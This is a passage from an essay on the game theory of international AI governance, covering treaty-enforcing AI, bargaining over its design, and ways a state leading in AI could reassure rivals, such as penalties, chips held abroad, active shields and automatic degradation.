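| All five | 17% | Almost zero |

Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system so that it runs only with the permission of several independent parties. If all of them must agree, any one of them can switch it off.

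If each state can shut down the enforcer alone, each can also leave the agreement at will. Such a system therefore depends on fast detection and slow breakout, just as a treaty with no enforcer does. In a group of five states, requiring three to agree to a shutdown makes it harder to leave, but any three could then disable the enforcer and attack the other two.

### Fighting over the design

States that would all prefer an enforcer to an arms race may still disagree about what it should enforce. The longer the arrangement will last, the more they can gain by holding out for better terms. Suppose a state could increase its share of the prize by 0.1 a year, and each year of deadlock reduces its payoff by 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the larger share is worth a deadlock of almost two years. At δ = 0.99, it is worth a deadlock of about 18 years, during which the states might go to war.

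The two sides may also disagree about when an enforced deal should start. In the power-shift example, B would get 3 from a deal that reflected today's balance of power. If it could wait one period and then sign a deal that gave it 70 per cent, it would get 6.6. A would get only 3.4 if they waited, compared with 6 from fighting now, so it would threaten war unless B signed now. B should give in if it believed the threat, since it could expect only 2 from a war. If it thought A was bluffing, it might refuse, and the two could go to war over when the deal should start.

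States may find it easier to agree before they know which of them will be strong. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such deals to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes. If two states each had an even chance of winning everything in a race to superintelligence, both might prefer a guaranteed half. Once one had won, it would have no reason to share. But an early deal would help only if it bound the winner, so the states would need the enforcer in place before the race ended.

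The technical details could be just as contentious. Patell and Guest point out that if weapons were designed to fire only after an enemy attack, each side would favour criteria for recognising an attack that it privately knew how to fool. A treaty-enforcing AI would have the same problem with its sensors. Patell and Guest suggest that states might agree more easily on simple limits, such as where a weapon may operate.

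### Reassurance from a dominant state

If states cannot agree on a common enforcer, one of them may become powerful enough to impose its will on the rest. Rivals that expected this might start a preventive war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival.

In one model, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage over state B. A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first publicly promises not to exploit its advantage and accepts a penalty m for breaking that promise. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which reduces each side's payoff by c. If B doesn't attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it gives an aggressive A a payoff of VD − m, a restrained A a payoff of −m, and B a payoff of −VB. If A doesn't exploit it, both get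 0.

Suppose c = 5, VD = 50 and VB = 40. Without a promise, B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 12.5 per cent chance (5/40) that A is aggressive. If the penalty m is at least 50, even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking its promise, so B can safely wait. If the penalty is 20, an aggressive A still gains 30 by breaking its promise, so the promise gives B no more reason to trust A. In general, a promise that both types of A would make can keep the peace only if m is at least VD.

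Patell and Guest call this kind of signal "tying hands", because A loses something only if it breaks its word. A could instead give up something valuable immediately to show good faith. In many bargaining models such a sacrifice is convincing because a bluffer would not make it, but it fails here because an aggressive A has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one. An aggressive A would give up as much as 55 to avoid losing 5 in the war and go on to gain 50, while a restrained A would give up at most 5. Any sacrifice too large for an aggressive A would therefore also be too large for a restrained one. Promising to give something up later, whatever happens, fails for the same reason.

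Tying hands is also difficult because of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty must still matter after A has become far more powerful. If A's economy grew tenfold, a fine that seems enormous today might then seem small. Damage to its reputation might matter less too, since other countries would have little power to punish it.

The type-shift problem is that A's leaders or their aims may change. Suppose a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. B waits only if p is at most c/VB, which is again 12.5 per cent. This limit applies only if an aggressive A would break the promise despite the penalty. With a penalty of 50, leaders who valued domination at 50 would still keep the promise, but leaders who valued domination at 100 would not.

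These conditions are severe because they assume that A will certainly gain a decisive advantage. In reality, B might think there was a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage was possible, a 50 per cent chance that A would get it first, and a 60 per cent chance that A would then exploit it. B's expected loss from waiting would be 0.15 × 40, or 6, so it would attack. If A could lower the chance of exploitation to 40 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 4 and B would wait, so partial reassurance might be enough.

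Patell and Guest suggest that several modest measures could together reassure other countries. The United States could appoint leaders with a record of restraint, strengthen Congress's control over the use of force, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave. But some of these measures might alarm rivals by suggesting that the government already expected to have powerful new weapons.

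### Removing the option to attack

A could also place something valuable in escrow with a third party, which returns it only if A keeps its promise. This meets the same condition as before if the deposit is worth at least 50, but it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to punish A. If A got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips permanently in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

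A might try to recover the chips by force. If it had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, the deposit would have to be worth 125 instead of 50. The host could make recovery harder by destroying the chips as soon as A attacked its rival, so that A would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

Active shields are weapons with built-in limits that make them hard or impossible to use for a first strike. Some might unlock only after an enemy had attacked, and others might shut down if they crossed a border. In the model, a perfect shield would remove A's option to exploit its advantage, so B would not need to know A's intentions or trust that they would last. But B would have to be sure that nobody could remove the limits, and that A had no other weapons strong enough for a first strike. The sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides, because A might fake an attack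 to unlock its weapons and B might hide a real one to keep them locked.

A could make similar promises about its AI systems, for example by building them without the ability to design new weapons or by training them to refuse. Patell and Guest point out that current training methods cannot guarantee refusal. Even a system that never worked on weapons might make scientific discoveries that others could use to build them.

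Automatic degradation would leave A able to attack but lock or destroy some of its most important assets if it did. A strike might, for instance, cut off power to A's own military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, in which UN sanctions would return after a participant reported a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to continue suspending them. Allowing someone to cancel the punishment would help after a false alarm, but a dominant state might find a way to cancel its own. If no one could cancel it, an enemy that could fake the evidence of a first strike might disable A's defences.

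A could also build new AI systems or weapons that don't have the lock. Patell and Guest suggest that building them could trigger the punishment, but someone would then have to monitor all of A's AI development closely enough to notice it.
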